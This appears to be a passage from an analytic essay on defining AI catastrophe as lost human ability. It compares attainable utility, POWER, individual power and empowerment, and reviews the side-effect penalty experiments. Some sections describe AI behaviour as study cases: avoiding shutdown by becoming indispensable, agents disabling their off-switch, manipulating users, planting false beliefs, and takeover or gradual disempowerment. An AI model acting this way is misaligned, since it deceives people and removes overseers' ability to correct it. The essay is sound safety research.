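Later in 2020, Turner proposed a test that the granting AI passes and the ignoring AI fails. An AI is *non-obstructive* for a set of goals if, for every goal in the set, people who held that goal would do at least as well with the AI on as with it off. For each goal *P* in the set:

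*V*(*P*, on, pol(*P*)) ≥ *V*(*P*, off, pol(*P*))

Here pol(*P*) is the policy people would follow if *P* were their goal, and *V* is how well things would then turn out by the standard of *P*. Like the model in goal-attainment capability, pol is supposed to reflect people's actual abilities.

In Turner's toy example, a person without the AI can have either donuts or dogs. If the AI always produces pancakes once it is on, it obstructs every goal that ranks donuts or dogs above pancakes. If it always produces dogs instead, it obstructs a different set of goals. The AI can avoid obstructing any of these goals only if it lets the outcome depend on what people want, for example by letting them redirect it. Turner therefore thinks a dictator AI would obstruct most goals if it faithfully served the values people had when they switched it on.

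The test is strict because a gain for one goal can't make up for a loss on another. Taken literally, it would reject an AI that made people very slightly worse at one thing and far better at everything else, so Turner allows a small margin. The set of goals also needs some limits, since switching on any AI defeats the goal that nobody ever does so. The comparison with leaving the AI off can also mislead, because an AI that kills everyone passes the test if they would soon have died anyway.

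Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, treat non-obstruction as a formal account of human control and describe a loophole in ordinary obedience. An AI can obey every shutdown order and still avoid being shut down by making itself indispensable, because a careful person won't give the order if the consequences would be terrible. They close the loophole by requiring that shutting the AI down never leave the person below a neutral level of expected utility. Dependence creates a similar problem for a yearly on-or-off comparison, because the AI passes the comparison more easily as life without it gets worse.

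### Trauma and manipulation

An event can also change the person, such as a trauma that harms only humans. TurnTrout blames the loss of ability on "the delicacy of our implementation", meaning the minds people use to pursue any goal.

This explanation works only if we stop assuming perfect play. A traumatised person may have the same tools and physical options as before. The best policy available to them is then still the one a calm and healthy person would follow, so their attainable utility doesn't change. A model of actual behaviour shows the loss. If trauma makes the person with 20 options only 5 times as likely to pick the option they want as any other, instead of 21 times, their chance of getting it falls from 0.53 to 0.21, whichever of the twenty goals they have.

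Some injuries to the mind are narrower. An illness might leave people unable to feel joy or affection but still able to build red cubes and pursue most other goals as well as before. Under the many-goals definition, this would be only a small loss, though most people would call it a disaster.

Manipulation can change what people want without reducing their abilities. Goal-attainment capability describes how well a person would do with each possible goal, whatever goal they actually have. Suppose an AI persuades everyone to want whatever it was going to do anyway, and then leaves them alone. Nobody will ever pursue their old goals again, but because they could pursue those goals as well as before if they returned to them, there is no loss under the definition.

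The answer changes if the AI would persuade anyone who returned to an old goal to give it up again. Such a person would be unlikely to reach that goal, so their capability for it is low. In Turner's similar example of manipulation, a shopper asks an AI for help choosing shoes and ends up with blue ones, whatever they wanted at the start. People who wanted another colour do worse with the AI on, so it is obstructive. The test detects an AI that stops people's choices from depending on their goals, but not one that replaces their goals and lets their choices follow the new ones.

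An AI can corrupt people's choices without changing the results. In a small model by Carey and Everitt, more conversation with a chatbot is equally likely to benefit a user, with a utility of 1, or harm them, with a utility of −1. Shutting the chatbot down has a utility of 0. An honest chatbot that does as the user asks produces an expected utility of 1/2. Another chatbot manipulates the user into asking for the opposite of what is good for them, then does the opposite of what they ask. The two reversals cancel out, so the user gets the same results. The manipulative chatbot fails Carey and Everitt's standard for control, but a measure based only on outcomes rates the two chatbots equally.

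A measure of ability can even favour deception. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their machine might give people false beliefs about one another when the truth would leave them able to achieve less. For example, people in a fishing village might respect the catch limit only as long as they believe that everybody does, when in fact a few cheat. By hiding the cheating, the machine would preserve the fish and much of what the villagers can do as a result. Heitzig and Potham suggest that designers could penalise the machine for such false beliefs, but they aren't sure that the behaviour is undesirable, since it occurs only when it increases human power overall.

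### Disempowerment that falls short of catastrophe

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes three things people might mean by saying that AI could disempower humanity. *Domination* means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people. *Incapacitation* means that people lose the capacity to build good everyday lives, with food, shelter and friendships. *Disenfranchisement* means that humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation.

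These don't always occur together. An AI could control human labour by getting rich and hiring people, which needn't make their everyday lives worse. It could protect itself from humans by keeping a few dangerous technologies away from them, much as governments already do. It could also steer civilisation by shaping what people prefer and believe. Bales doesn't count this as disenfranchisement but thinks it raises similar problems.

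Bales's definition of domination, like Pettit's, covers power that nobody ever uses, but it requires the power to be illegitimate. A basketball coach who directs the players with their consent and for their benefit has legitimate power over them, and so doesn't disempower them. Whether the granting AI dominates people therefore depends on whether its rule is legitimate. Answering that moral question takes more than a value-neutral measure of ability, but it doesn't require a list of human goals.

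*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) uses these distinctions against a well-known argument that AI systems will seek power, disempower humanity and thereby cause an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe would permanently destroy humanity's potential for a good future. Drawing on Bales, Thorstad points out that several forms of disempowerment could fall well short of that. Thorstad adds that power in Turner's sense, the ability to achieve a range of goals, matches none of Bales's three. An agent could seek such power to help humanity.

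Defining catastrophe as lost ability seems to avoid Thorstad's objection, but partly through choice of words. Suppose that AI systems make every decision about the course of civilisation, while people keep their homes, their friends and work they enjoy. These people are disenfranchised but not incapacitated. Even if the definition counts their situation as a catastrophe, it is unclear whether they should dread it as much as extinction. Turner accepted in the exchange with Sauer that some catastrophes are much worse than others, and that releasing an AI whose only goal is paperclips would be better than letting somebody release one whose goal is to hurt people. How much people lose in the example above depends on how many of the goals under consideration concern civilisation as a whole and how many concern a person's own life.

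## How the loss is measured across many goals

Once we have chosen a set of goals, we can measure how much an event changes people's ability to achieve each one. A flood that destroys a town makes its people less able to achieve most goals they might have, but more able to achieve one or two, such as keeping the valley empty. To decide whether the overall loss is large, we have to combine these changes into one figure, and which events rank as worst depends on how we combine them.

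### The average over goals

The simplest figure is an average. For each goal, subtract the attainable utility after the event from the attainable utility before it, then average the differences, giving each goal its weight in the goal distribution. Turner and colleagues build their measure of power on average attainable utility, with two adjustments:

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[AU(*s*, *R*) − *R*(*s*)]

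Here E is the average over the goal distribution. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent gets the reward for its present state whatever it does next. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. For example, a goal with a reward of 1 at every step has an attainable utility of 10 when γ is 0.9. Subtracting the first reward leaves 9, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 1, as it would for any other γ.

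Suppose a person can move to any one of *n* final outcomes and stay there, and each goal gives each outcome an independent value drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. A person who takes the best outcome for their goal then gets *n*/(*n* + 1) on average. This is because the *n* values divide the range from 0 to 1 into *n* + 1 gaps with the same average length, so the highest value is on average 1/(*n* + 1) below 1.

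With nine outcomes available, the average across goals is 0.9. If an event removes eight of them, the average falls to 0.5, even if the remaining outcome is extinction. The average would fall to zero only if every goal valued the remaining outcome at 0, but in this distribution as many goals favour extinction as oppose it. One goal in nine loses nothing, because the remaining outcome was already the best one for that goal.

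A person with no choice therefore gets 0.5, so that is a better zero point than 0. On a scale from 0.5 to 1, where 1 means getting the best conceivable outcome every time, the person with nine outcomes starts four-fifths of the way up and falls to the bottom.

In the shore and island example, if each of the three states gets a random value in the same way, POWER is about 0.65 on the shore and exactly 0.5 on both the island and the seabed. The agent loses as much POWER by landing safely as by drowning, because the model treats the island and the seabed as single states that the agent can't leave. A model that included what people can do on an island would give the two different POWER.

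### Individual power in bits

Heitzig and Potham combine goals differently. They start from goal-attainment capability, the discounted probability that a person who pursued a goal would reach it, and define *individual power* as:

*I*(*s*) = log₂ Σ *C*(*s*, *g*)^ζ, with ζ > 1

The sum includes every possible goal. Someone who can reach any of eight goals for certain has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power, equivalent to three free yes-or-no choices. Nine certain goals give 3.17 bits, and one gives 0. If the person can reach each of the eight goals only half the time and ζ is 2, the sum is 8 × 0.5² = 2, so they have log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

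Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from seven requirements. The first three are that power depends only on the list of capabilities, not on which goal each belongs to; that it rises smoothly with every capability; and that if a capability is the same in two situations, it doesn't affect which situation gives more power. A theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu then implies that power must be a sum of transformed capabilities, perhaps with a further transformation of the total.

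Adding a goal that the person has no chance of reaching must also leave their individual power unchanged, so a capability of 0 must contribute 0 to the sum. An average would fail this requirement. Adding nine unreachable goals to nine certain ones lowers the average capability from 1 to 0.5, but individual power stays at 3.17 bits.

The fifth requirement, a preference for reliability, is that shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase power. This makes the transformation curve upwards. The sixth is that multiplying every capability by the same factor, as a general delay would, must never reverse the ranking of two situations. Only the transformation *C*^ζ, with ζ above 1, meets all six requirements.

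The logarithm comes from the last requirement, that a person's power in two parts of life must add up if those parts don't affect each other. Someone who can choose freely among four jobs and eight towns has 2 bits of power from the jobs and 3 bits from the towns. The total is 5 bits, which is log₂ of the 32 possible combinations.

The average and the logarithm give very different accounts of which losses are large:

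| Outcomes within reach | Average best value | Individual power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 3.17 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 6.63 |
| 999 | 0.999 | 9.96 |

A fall from 999 outcomes to 99 lowers the average by 0.009, while a fall from nine to one lowers it by 0.4, about 44 times as much. Measured in bits, the first loss is slightly larger, at 3.33 compared with 3.17.

Much of this disagreement comes from assuming that no outcome can be worth more than 1. With 99 outcomes to choose from, a person nearly always finds one worth close to 1, so the other 900 hardly matter. Suppose instead that the values follow an exponential distribution, in which most outcomes are worth little and a few are worth a great deal. (Turner and colleagues' definition requires bounded values, so this goes beyond it.) The average best value among *n* outcomes is then 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*,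 which grows roughly like a logarithm. The first loss becomes 2.3 and the second 1.8, so the first is larger, as it is when measured in bits. Anyone who thinks that humanity's best possible futures are vastly better than its merely good ones should therefore worry about the first kind of loss, even when many good futures remain.

The preference for reliability also has the odd consequence that a person's score can be negative. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2 partly because it makes the scale symmetrical. With eight possible outcomes, a person in full control has 3 bits, a person forced into one outcome has 0, and a person whose outcome depends entirely on a fair eight-sided die has −3. They interpret the last case as nature having all the power.

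But suppose the forced outcome is death, which is only one of the die's eight faces. The person who will certainly die then has more power than the person who will probably live. The average is 0.5 for both, which seems better as a measure of control, but it also doesn't show which situation is worse.

### Empowerment and goals

An older measure, *empowerment*, leaves out goals. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to later states. This is the largest number of bits the agent could send, through its actions, to someone who sees only the resulting state of the world. When each action's result is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach, so nine reachable states again give 3.17 bits.

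Turner and colleagues object that empowerment depends on an arbitrary choice of how many steps ahead to look, and in some environments it keeps changing as that number alternates between odd and even. Looking only at the state after a fixed number of steps can also miss control over the path to that state. Suppose one diner chooses between two main courses and then freely between two desserts, while another diner's main course determines the dessert. If the later state doesn't record the main course, both diners have 1 bit of empowerment at each course, although only the first can choose any combination.

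For catastrophes, the more serious problem is that empowerment counts control over things that matter to no goal in the set. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a machine can respond to a person in two ways over three steps. In the first, the machine blocks all four of the person's possible goals but lets them operate seven switches that do nothing useful. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, so there are 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. In the second, the switches do not work, but the person can reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or never reach one. That gives 13 histories, or 3.70 bits, so empowerment is much higher when every goal is blocked.

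The paper links empowerment to individual power through a quantity called *goal revelation*, which is how much an observer who watches what happens can learn about the goal the person was pursuing. If people reliably get what they pursue, the observer can tell what they were after. Individual power therefore sets a minimum for goal revelation. Empowerment sets a maximum, because a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions. (The minimum assumes that no two goals can both succeed in the same history and that none is already achieved.)

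Because of these limits, a collapse of empowerment implies a collapse of individual power, but steady empowerment doesn't show that people can still reach their goals. Goal revelation isn't a substitute either. Suppose a control panel gives a person whichever of two outcomes they want 90% of the time, and otherwise fails in a way that doesn't depend on the goal. Goal revelation is then 0.9 bits. It stays at 0.9 bits if somebody swaps the two controls and the person keeps using them as before, even though the person now never gets what they want.

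Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states, five goals and eight actions. The predicted order held in all 50,000 states. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497, and the minimum from individual power 0.274. Empowerment and goal revelation were highest in the same state in 57.8% of environments, and goal revelation and the minimum in 41.8%. Randomly chosen states would have matched 2% of the time, so the measures are clearly related. But they still often disagreed, even though these environments contained no useless switches or swapped controls.

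The evidence that a machine can use individual power in practice is more limited. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham simulated a small grid with one robot, one human and a locked door that the human couldn't open. The human wanted to reach a square behind the door, but the robot didn't know this and treated every open square as a possible goal. The robot first learned a model of how the human would act for each goal. It then learned its own behaviour by trial and error, with a reward based only on the human's power (with ζ = 2). In all five runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

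That last step is the most interesting, because a person can't get through an unlocked door while a robot is standing in it. But a robot that maximised empowerment would have much the same reason to open the door, since doing so also increases the number of squares the human can reach. The simulation supports the idea of helping people by increasing what they can reach, but it doesn't test cases where the formulas give different results.

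### The baseline for a drop

Measuring a drop also requires a baseline to compare with the situation after an event. The obvious choice is the situation just before the event. Another is what would have happened without it.

Different baselines can give opposite answers about whether humanity has lost power. Suppose that humanity has 10 bits of power today, on some agreed way of combining people's power, and that in fifty years it would have 11 bits without advanced AI, or 15 with AI that people control. If people instead lose control of AI but share in some of the wealth it creates, they might end up with 10.5 bits. That is half a bit more than they have today, half a bit less than they would have had without advanced AI, and 4.5 bits less than if they had controlled it.

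*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a future much like this, which it calls *relative disempowerment*. People keep significant wealth, and may even become richer through shares, redistribution or a basic income, but AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions. Eventually, almost all economic activity might serve purposes unrelated to people. The paper counts this as an enormous loss of human potential, even if nobody's quality of life falls below today's level. That judgment requires a baseline in which people would have kept the ability to direct the new resources. This baseline is reasonable if such a future is achievable, but a sufficiently optimistic baseline would make almost any disappointing century count as a catastrophe.

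Attainable utility partly avoids the choice because it already measures what people could achieve in the future. If people can still steer towards the good future, their attainable utility is high, and it falls when they no longer can. Comparing it with its value the moment before is then enough to show the loss of potential. This works only if we assume that people would follow the best policy, which goal-attainment capability does not assume, for good reasons.

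### Temporary losses

How much a temporary loss matters under POWER depends on the discount rate, γ. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move with certainty between two states in one step, in either direction, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, for rewards between 0 and 1. By the same reasoning, an event lowers POWER by at most 1 − γ^*k* if people can return to their old situation in *k* steps. With steps of one year and γ = 0.99, a loss that people can reverse in ten years lowers POWER by at most 0.1, while one that takes a century to reverse can lower it by up to 0.63. If γ is close enough to 1, even a dark age hardly counts as a loss, provided humanity is sure to recover.

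A later recovery may not make up for a dark age if the people who live through it never see the recovery. Heitzig and Potham don't want a machine to take away people's power now in exchange for more later, so their measure of long-term power gives extra weight to low points. In a simple version for one person, without discounting, we add up 2^(−*I*) over the years, where *I* is the person's power in bits each year, and a higher total is worse. Ten years at 3 bits give 1.25. If one of those years falls to 0 bits, which means the person has no choice at all, the total rises to 2.13. If all ten years fall to 2.5 bits, it rises only to 1.77, although the person has lost 5 bits in all instead of 3.

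### Gradual disempowerment and thresholds

The word "event" also fits Kulveit and colleagues' scenario poorly, because the loss could happen without one. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because these systems depend on human work. Workers' pay has made up around 60% of US national income for over a century. If AI does the work more cheaply, firms that keep people in charge lose to firms that don't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. People might try to use politics to protect their economic position, but increasingly wealthy companies can influence politics too. Kulveit and colleagues think this process could become effectively irreversible and even end in extinction, without any AI system plotting to seize power.

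*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The forecast may be wrong if that assumption is. But the definition should handle the scenario whether or not it is likely.

A year-by-year comparison can't detect a catastrophe that happens gradually. If people lose 3% of their remaining ability every year, they have only 22% of it left after fifty years, but no single year's loss comes near a threshold of, say, 10%. The speed-limit example raised the same problem about deaths, since whether they amount to a catastrophe depends on what we count as one event. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. The critical event might be one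 that people would easily have survived fifty years earlier, in which case most of the loss comes from the decline before it.

Forecasts make the comparison harder still. A person's goal-attainment capability today, for a goal they haven't reached, is the discounted average of its possible values tomorrow. Suppose the goal is that people still govern themselves in 2100. If the model correctly predicts that they won't, whatever any one person tries, the capability is 0 today and stays at 0, so it doesn't drop in the year when people actually lose control. Attainable utility for humanity as a whole, by contrast, stays high as long as some joint policy could stop the decline, and falls at the point of no return, which people might pass without noticing. To make the decline visible in the capability figures, we could measure capability each year for goals a fixed time ahead, such as people governing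 themselves ten years later.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest a way to monitor something similar from records of how people use an AI system. Their method compares how often people achieve the goal they pursue with how often they would achieve it by chance, and uses this to calculate a minimum for goal revelation. With four goals, exactly one of which succeeds each time, the minimum is 2 bits if people always succeed, 0.64 if they succeed 70% of the time, and 0 if they do no better than chance. It rises again to 0.42 if they never succeed, because consistent failure also reveals something about what they wanted. Anyone who uses this figure as a warning must therefore also check the success rate. They also warn against training a system to raise the figure, because that would corrupt the measurement.

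None of this determines how large a drop must be to count as a catastrophe. Heitzig and Potham mention rules that would forbid a machine to let long-term human power fall over time, or below its starting level, but note that such rules might be impossible to satisfy. They also suggest using the power of the current generation, continued forever, as a minimum. These rules allow no drop, which may suit a cautious machine but would make every small setback a catastrophe.

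Irreversibility alone isn't enough to make a loss catastrophic, because people also lose small things permanently, such as a manuscript in a fire. The threshold must also specify the size of the loss, which the formulas don't determine. Somebody has to choose it, as with the threshold *n* in Peterson's definition. That choice requires a view about how much lost ability is too much, but not a ranking of goals.

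### Goals that extinction achieves

Andrew Jacob Sauer raised a different problem in a comment on TurnTrout's essay. An asteroid strike that kills everyone isn't bad by every standard humans care about, because it prevents torture "quite smoothly", along with nearly everything else people want to avoid.

Suppose the set contains the opposite of every goal in it. For example, it contains both the goal that there are cities in 2100 and the goal that there are none. Extinction achieves exactly one goal in each pair and rules out the other. If people could previously achieve either goal in any pair with probability 0.8, the average capability falls from 0.8 to 0.5. With ζ = 2, the sum for each pair falls from 1.28 to 1, so individual power falls by only 0.36 bits, however many pairs there are. If the earlier probability was 0.7, the sum for each pair rises from 0.98 to 1, so extinction slightly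 increases individual power.

Heitzig and Potham avoid this result in examples where each final outcome is a separate goal, since extinction then achieves only one of many goals. But their requirements for individual power don't rule out a set of paired goals. The average does better here because it still falls in both cases.

Sauer also argued that if we call both a takeover by a paperclip-making AI and the work of an AI that aims to cause harm catastrophes, readers can't tell from the word how much worse the second is. Turner agreed that the second is worse, but replied that we also call many outcomes good without meaning that each is as good as possible.

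This is a convincing defence of the word, but the amount of lost ability may not show which of two catastrophes is worse. If one AI tortures people and another kills them painlessly, and each leaves them with a single forced outcome, both catastrophes score 0.5 on the average and 0 bits of individual power. The torture doesn't affect either figure, because a random goal is as likely to favour it as to oppose it. If the cruel AI lets its victims choose among nine torments, they score 0.9 and 3.17 bits, well above the victims of the painless extinction. That ranking would reverse only if the goal distribution gave more weight to goals that oppose torture than to goals that favour it.

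## Which goals are counted and with what weight

Turner concedes in a footnote to the 2020 essay that the idea of a machine reducing everyone else's attainable utility assumes a *prior* over their goals, meaning a probability distribution chosen before looking at any evidence. Turner thought the assumption was "not a big deal" in a conceptual tool, since "you know it when you see it".

Relying on people to recognise a catastrophe when they see one is reasonable for an asteroid strike, but a rule for governments or machines also has to settle less obvious cases. People who recognise a catastrophe are also already using their sense of which goals matter, so a value-neutral definition needs a goal distribution that somebody could write down without that sense.

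### Equal weight on every goal

Heitzig and Potham give every goal the same weight in their formula for individual power. This favours none of the goals listed, but the list itself depends on how finely someone describes the world.

As an illustration, suppose that people live in a city and could move to a farm, a forest or a desert. An event then drives them into the desert for good. If the goals are the four places, and we ignore the discount for travel time, people go from four certain goals to one and lose 2 bits of individual power. Now suppose that somebody describes the desert as 100 different patterns of sand, any of which the people there can rake into place. The number of goals within reach falls from 103 to 100, and the loss is only 0.04 bits. Other descriptions of the same event give other answers:

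| Goals on the list | Within reach before | Within reach after | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being anywhere at all | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| City, farm, forest, 100 sand patterns | 103 | 100 | 0.04 |
| Desert, anywhere else | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| City, farm, forest, desert | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 ways of life in the city, farm, forest, desert | 103 | 1 | 6.69 |

Averaging over goals doesn't help. If the outcomes have random values, as before, the average value of the best available outcome falls by 0.3 when the outcomes are the four places, and by 0.0003 when the desert has 100 patterns.

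We could fix the second row by giving each sand pattern a hundredth of the city's weight, which brings the loss back to 2 bits. But then someone has to decide that all the sand patterns together count as much as one city. Most people would agree, or say the city counts far more, because they know what people do in cities. A scientist who studied only dunes might list the goals differently.

Heitzig and Potham put one condition on the list of goals, *coverage*, which requires every state of the world to belong to at least one goal. A designer therefore can't leave out the forest. Coverage also keeps individual power from falling below zero, because a person in any state has already achieved at least one goal. (The score of −3 for the eight-sided die came from an example without coverage, in which a person waiting for the throw had achieved nothing yet.) Heitzig and Potham call the condition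 crucial because without it their requirement about delays would leave no usable formula. But every row of the table satisfies coverage, and designers can still split one part of the world into a hundred goals or merge several parts into one goal.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge in an appendix that a list of goals can distort the measure, through error or manipulation, if some goals come in many more variants than others or are much broader. Their alternative is to count every state as a goal, which removes the need for a separate list. But someone still has to decide which states the model distinguishes, and a model that distinguishes 100 patterns of sand in a desert counts each one as a goal.

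Under the alternative, states that people pass through against their will also add to their measured power. Suppose guards march a prisoner through 100 more cells in a fixed order. Each cell is a goal that the prisoner is certain to reach. With γ = 0.99 and ζ = 2, the sum in the formula is about 44, so the prisoner has 5.4 bits of power, as much as someone who can choose freely among 44 goals.

### Goals about air molecules

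Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, raised a more extreme version of the problem in an online discussion of impact measures. Most differences between exact physical states of the world, such as differences in heat, air currents and the positions of molecules, don't interest people. Krakovna therefore expected random goals to mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules.

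Suppose each of the four places contains a million possible arrangements of air, and each goal gives every arrangement its own random value between 0 and 1. People can choose the place but not the arrangement, which is random. Every place then has an expected value of almost exactly 0.5, because a million random values average out. With all four places open, people can achieve 0.5003 on average, compared with 0.5 when only the desert is left. They lose almost nothing when the other three places close, because they could hardly affect goals of this kind in the first place.

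Measured by individual power, the loss almost disappears if each arrangement is a separate goal. A person who goes to the right place has a one-in-a-million chance of getting any particular arrangement there. The squares of these capabilities add up to four times as much before the event as after it, which by itself would again give a loss of 2 bits. But coverage requires a goal that contains the person's present state. The present arrangement therefore adds 1 to a sum that is otherwise a few millionths, so the totals before and after the event are nearly equal.

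One response is to limit what the agent can perceive. If it can't detect air molecules, all their arrangements look the same to it, as they do to people. Krakovna suggested this but noted that people can't see a poisonous gas either, and they would want the agent to detect it.

Turner replied that the goals in a real-world version of the measure would concern the agent's sensory inputs, so an arrangement of molecules that didn't affect any observation wouldn't matter. This approach still requires choosing a description, but of the sensory inputs rather than the world. A definition of catastrophe based on it would also count only goals about what people see, hear and feel. Someone who wants their grandchildren to do well after their own death has a goal about the world, and they will never be able to observe whether it was achieved.

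Turner's other reply was that the content of the goals hardly matters, because power helps achieve almost any of them. An agent that is dead or locked up can't arrange molecules or do anything else. How well this reply works depends on what counts as an ability. Attainable utility assumes the best possible policy, under which humanity might eventually build machines that arrange molecules to order, so an asteroid strike would take that ability away. Goal-attainment capability uses a model of how people actually behave, and since nobody today could achieve such a goal, the asteroid makes no difference to it. The reply is stronger for a very capable machine than for humans, whose losses are supposed to define a catastrophe.

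In 2021 Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Turner whether the goals should be about temperature and pressure instead of single molecules. Turner rejected both and said random goals should have the same form as the objective people find useful, which probably divides the world into objects. Filan then asked whether the right level of description was the part of human values that designers had to put in. Turner agreed, at least for modest uses such as a robot that shouldn't break things. For a machine that might take over the world, Turner thought the larger loss would come from it taking power, and by then doubted that adjusting what the machine maximises could cleanly prevent this.

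Krakovna told AXRP that the description should be as coarse as possible while capturing every difference that matters to people. If people prefer green vases to red ones, the description must distinguish the colours, but it needn't record where each molecule is. Krakovna hoped that an agent trained on household tasks would learn such features by itself.

This rule would remove the sand patterns from the list if nobody cared about them. It requires much less information than a full ranking of outcomes, but it still requires knowing what people care about. It also doesn't determine the weights. Wine lovers care about the differences between thousands of wines, so each wine would need its own state. A fire in a famous cellar could then remove more states than the loss of a region's only hospital. Krakovna suggested that designers could give more weight to goals that were more likely or more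 important to people, but wasn't sure whether a good description would make this unnecessary.

### Experiments with random goals

Random goals have nevertheless worked surprisingly well in practice. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, trained agents that lose points for changing their own ability to pursue other goals. For each action *a*, the agent's score is its ordinary reward minus this penalty:

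λ × Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*a*) − *Q*ᵢ(nothing)| / Σ *Q*ᵢ(nothing)

Here *Q*ᵢ is the Q-value for goal *i*, either of the action or of doing nothing. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty and was 0.67 by default. If there are five goals, each worth 100 when the agent does nothing, and an action lowers two of them by 50 each, the penalty is 0.67 × 100/500, or about 0.13, compared with an ordinary reward of 1 for completing a task.

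The agents moved around small grids that ended after at most 20 steps. In each trial, the program drew 30 random goals by giving every state of the grid a value between 0 and 1. None of the goals mentioned the mistake that the agent was supposed to avoid. The best version of the agent, which had a perfect model of the grid and planned nine steps ahead, avoided the mistake in all five worlds:

| World | Mistake to avoid | Ordinary agent | Agent with the penalty |
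|---|---|---|---|
| Options | pushing a crate into a corner for good | makes it | avoids it |
| Damage | bumping into a pacing human | makes it | avoids it |
| Correction | disabling its off-switch | makes it | avoids it |
| Offset | saving a vase, then putting it back in danger | avoids it | avoids it |
| Interference | stopping a pallet on its way to a human | avoids it | avoids it |

A version that learned without a model still disabled the off-switch, because the penalty was calculated only one step ahead and left out most of the delayed effect.

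In the Options world, five random goals were enough for the program to avoid side effects. Turner and colleagues argue that if the abilities to achieve different goals were unrelated, the program would have had to draw an enormous number of goals before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects". They conclude that an agent able to achieve one goal tends to be able to achieve others.

The desert example suggests that a small sample of random goals reliably detects a loss when the loss covers a large share of the possible states, which depends on how those states are described. If the four places are the only outcomes, a random goal has a three-in-four chance of ranking one of the lost places highest, and the chance that at least one of five random goals does so is 99.9%. If the list also includes 100 sand patterns as separate outcomes, the chance for five goals falls to 14%.

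*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) moved the test to SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, where each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. Small disturbances can spread unpredictably. The grids in the earlier tests had dozens of states, whereas SafeLife has billions. The agent earned points for tasks such as building patterns of grey cells or removing red ones. The agent had no instruction to leave the green patterns alone, but the researchers scored side effects by how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without it.

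With so many states, an agent would need far too much experience to learn how well it could pursue a goal that gives each state its own random value. The researchers instead used a single extra goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number, which became the reward for the extra goal. The agent then spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal before training on the real task with the penalty.

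When the task was to build grey patterns, the penalised agent caused 27.8% as many side effects as an agent trained by the same method without a penalty. It caused 63% as many in levels with more green cells, and 39% as many in levels where new yellow cells kept appearing at random, where it also earned 11% more reward. When the task was to remove red cells, the penalty prevented only a quarter of the side effects. The researchers mostly tested the agents on the levels they had trained on, but the penalty still reduced side effects when every attempt took place on a new level.

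These results depend on the choice of goal, which wasn't entirely random. The network had learned its number from pictures of the game, so the number reflected some of the ways those pictures vary. The researchers also tried a goal closer to random, a fixed random weighting of a blurred picture of the level. It prevented 48% of the side effects in the levels with yellow cells, but few in the other tasks. Adding goals had reduced side effects in the small grids but didn't help in SafeLife, where the agents did poorly with more than two. Turner and colleagues couldn't explain why. One possible reason is that the agents learned some of the goals badly.

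Turner told AXRP that nobody could formally explain why the first experiments had worked, and that this puzzle led to the later paper on power. Turner's 2022 dissertation presented the SafeLife results again. In 2021 Krakovna told AXRP that SafeLife was the most complex environment in which anyone had tested such measures, and hoped for tests in which an agent walks around a furnished room.

The experiments have a more basic limit as evidence about catastrophe, because they measure the agent's ability and not that of humans. In the 2018 essay *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner considered using humanity's attainable utility but found it too complicated and used the agent's as a proxy. Turner later said on the podcast AXRP that it is hard to specify what actions a human can take. The proxy is reasonable while people can redirect the agent, since they can then have it do whatever it is able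 to do. But it fails when a machine takes over the world, because the machine's abilities grow while people's shrink.

The penalty deals with this by discouraging gains in ability as well as losses. In the Correction world, the agent will be switched off unless it disables the switch, so in the good outcome it loses nearly all its abilities. A version penalized only for losses disabled the switch. The definition of catastrophe counts only losses, so it differs somewhat from the quantity that worked in these tests.

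The experiments don't resolve Krakovna's objection either, because their worlds left out details such as air. The states of the small grids recorded features such as the positions of the agent, the crate and the vase, which the designers included because they mattered to the test. Random goals over those states therefore had to be about such objects. SafeLife has far more states, but they too consist of objects that a game designer chose to include. The results support the claim that abilities rise and fall together once somebody has described the world sensibly, but they don't show how to find such a description without knowing what people care about.

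### More weight on simpler goals

It is also mathematically impossible to weight all goals equally, because there are infinitely many possible goals and no way to give them all the same positive weight so that the total is 1. A common solution in theoretical computer science is to give more complex goals less weight. If the shortest program that computes a goal is *L* bits long, the goal gets a weight of 2^(−*L*). The total then stays finite, provided that no program is the beginning of another. A goal with a 10-bit program gets a weight of about a thousandth, and one with a 30-bit program about a billionth. Turner's 2018 essay also included every goal that a computer could evaluate and combined them in a weighted sum.

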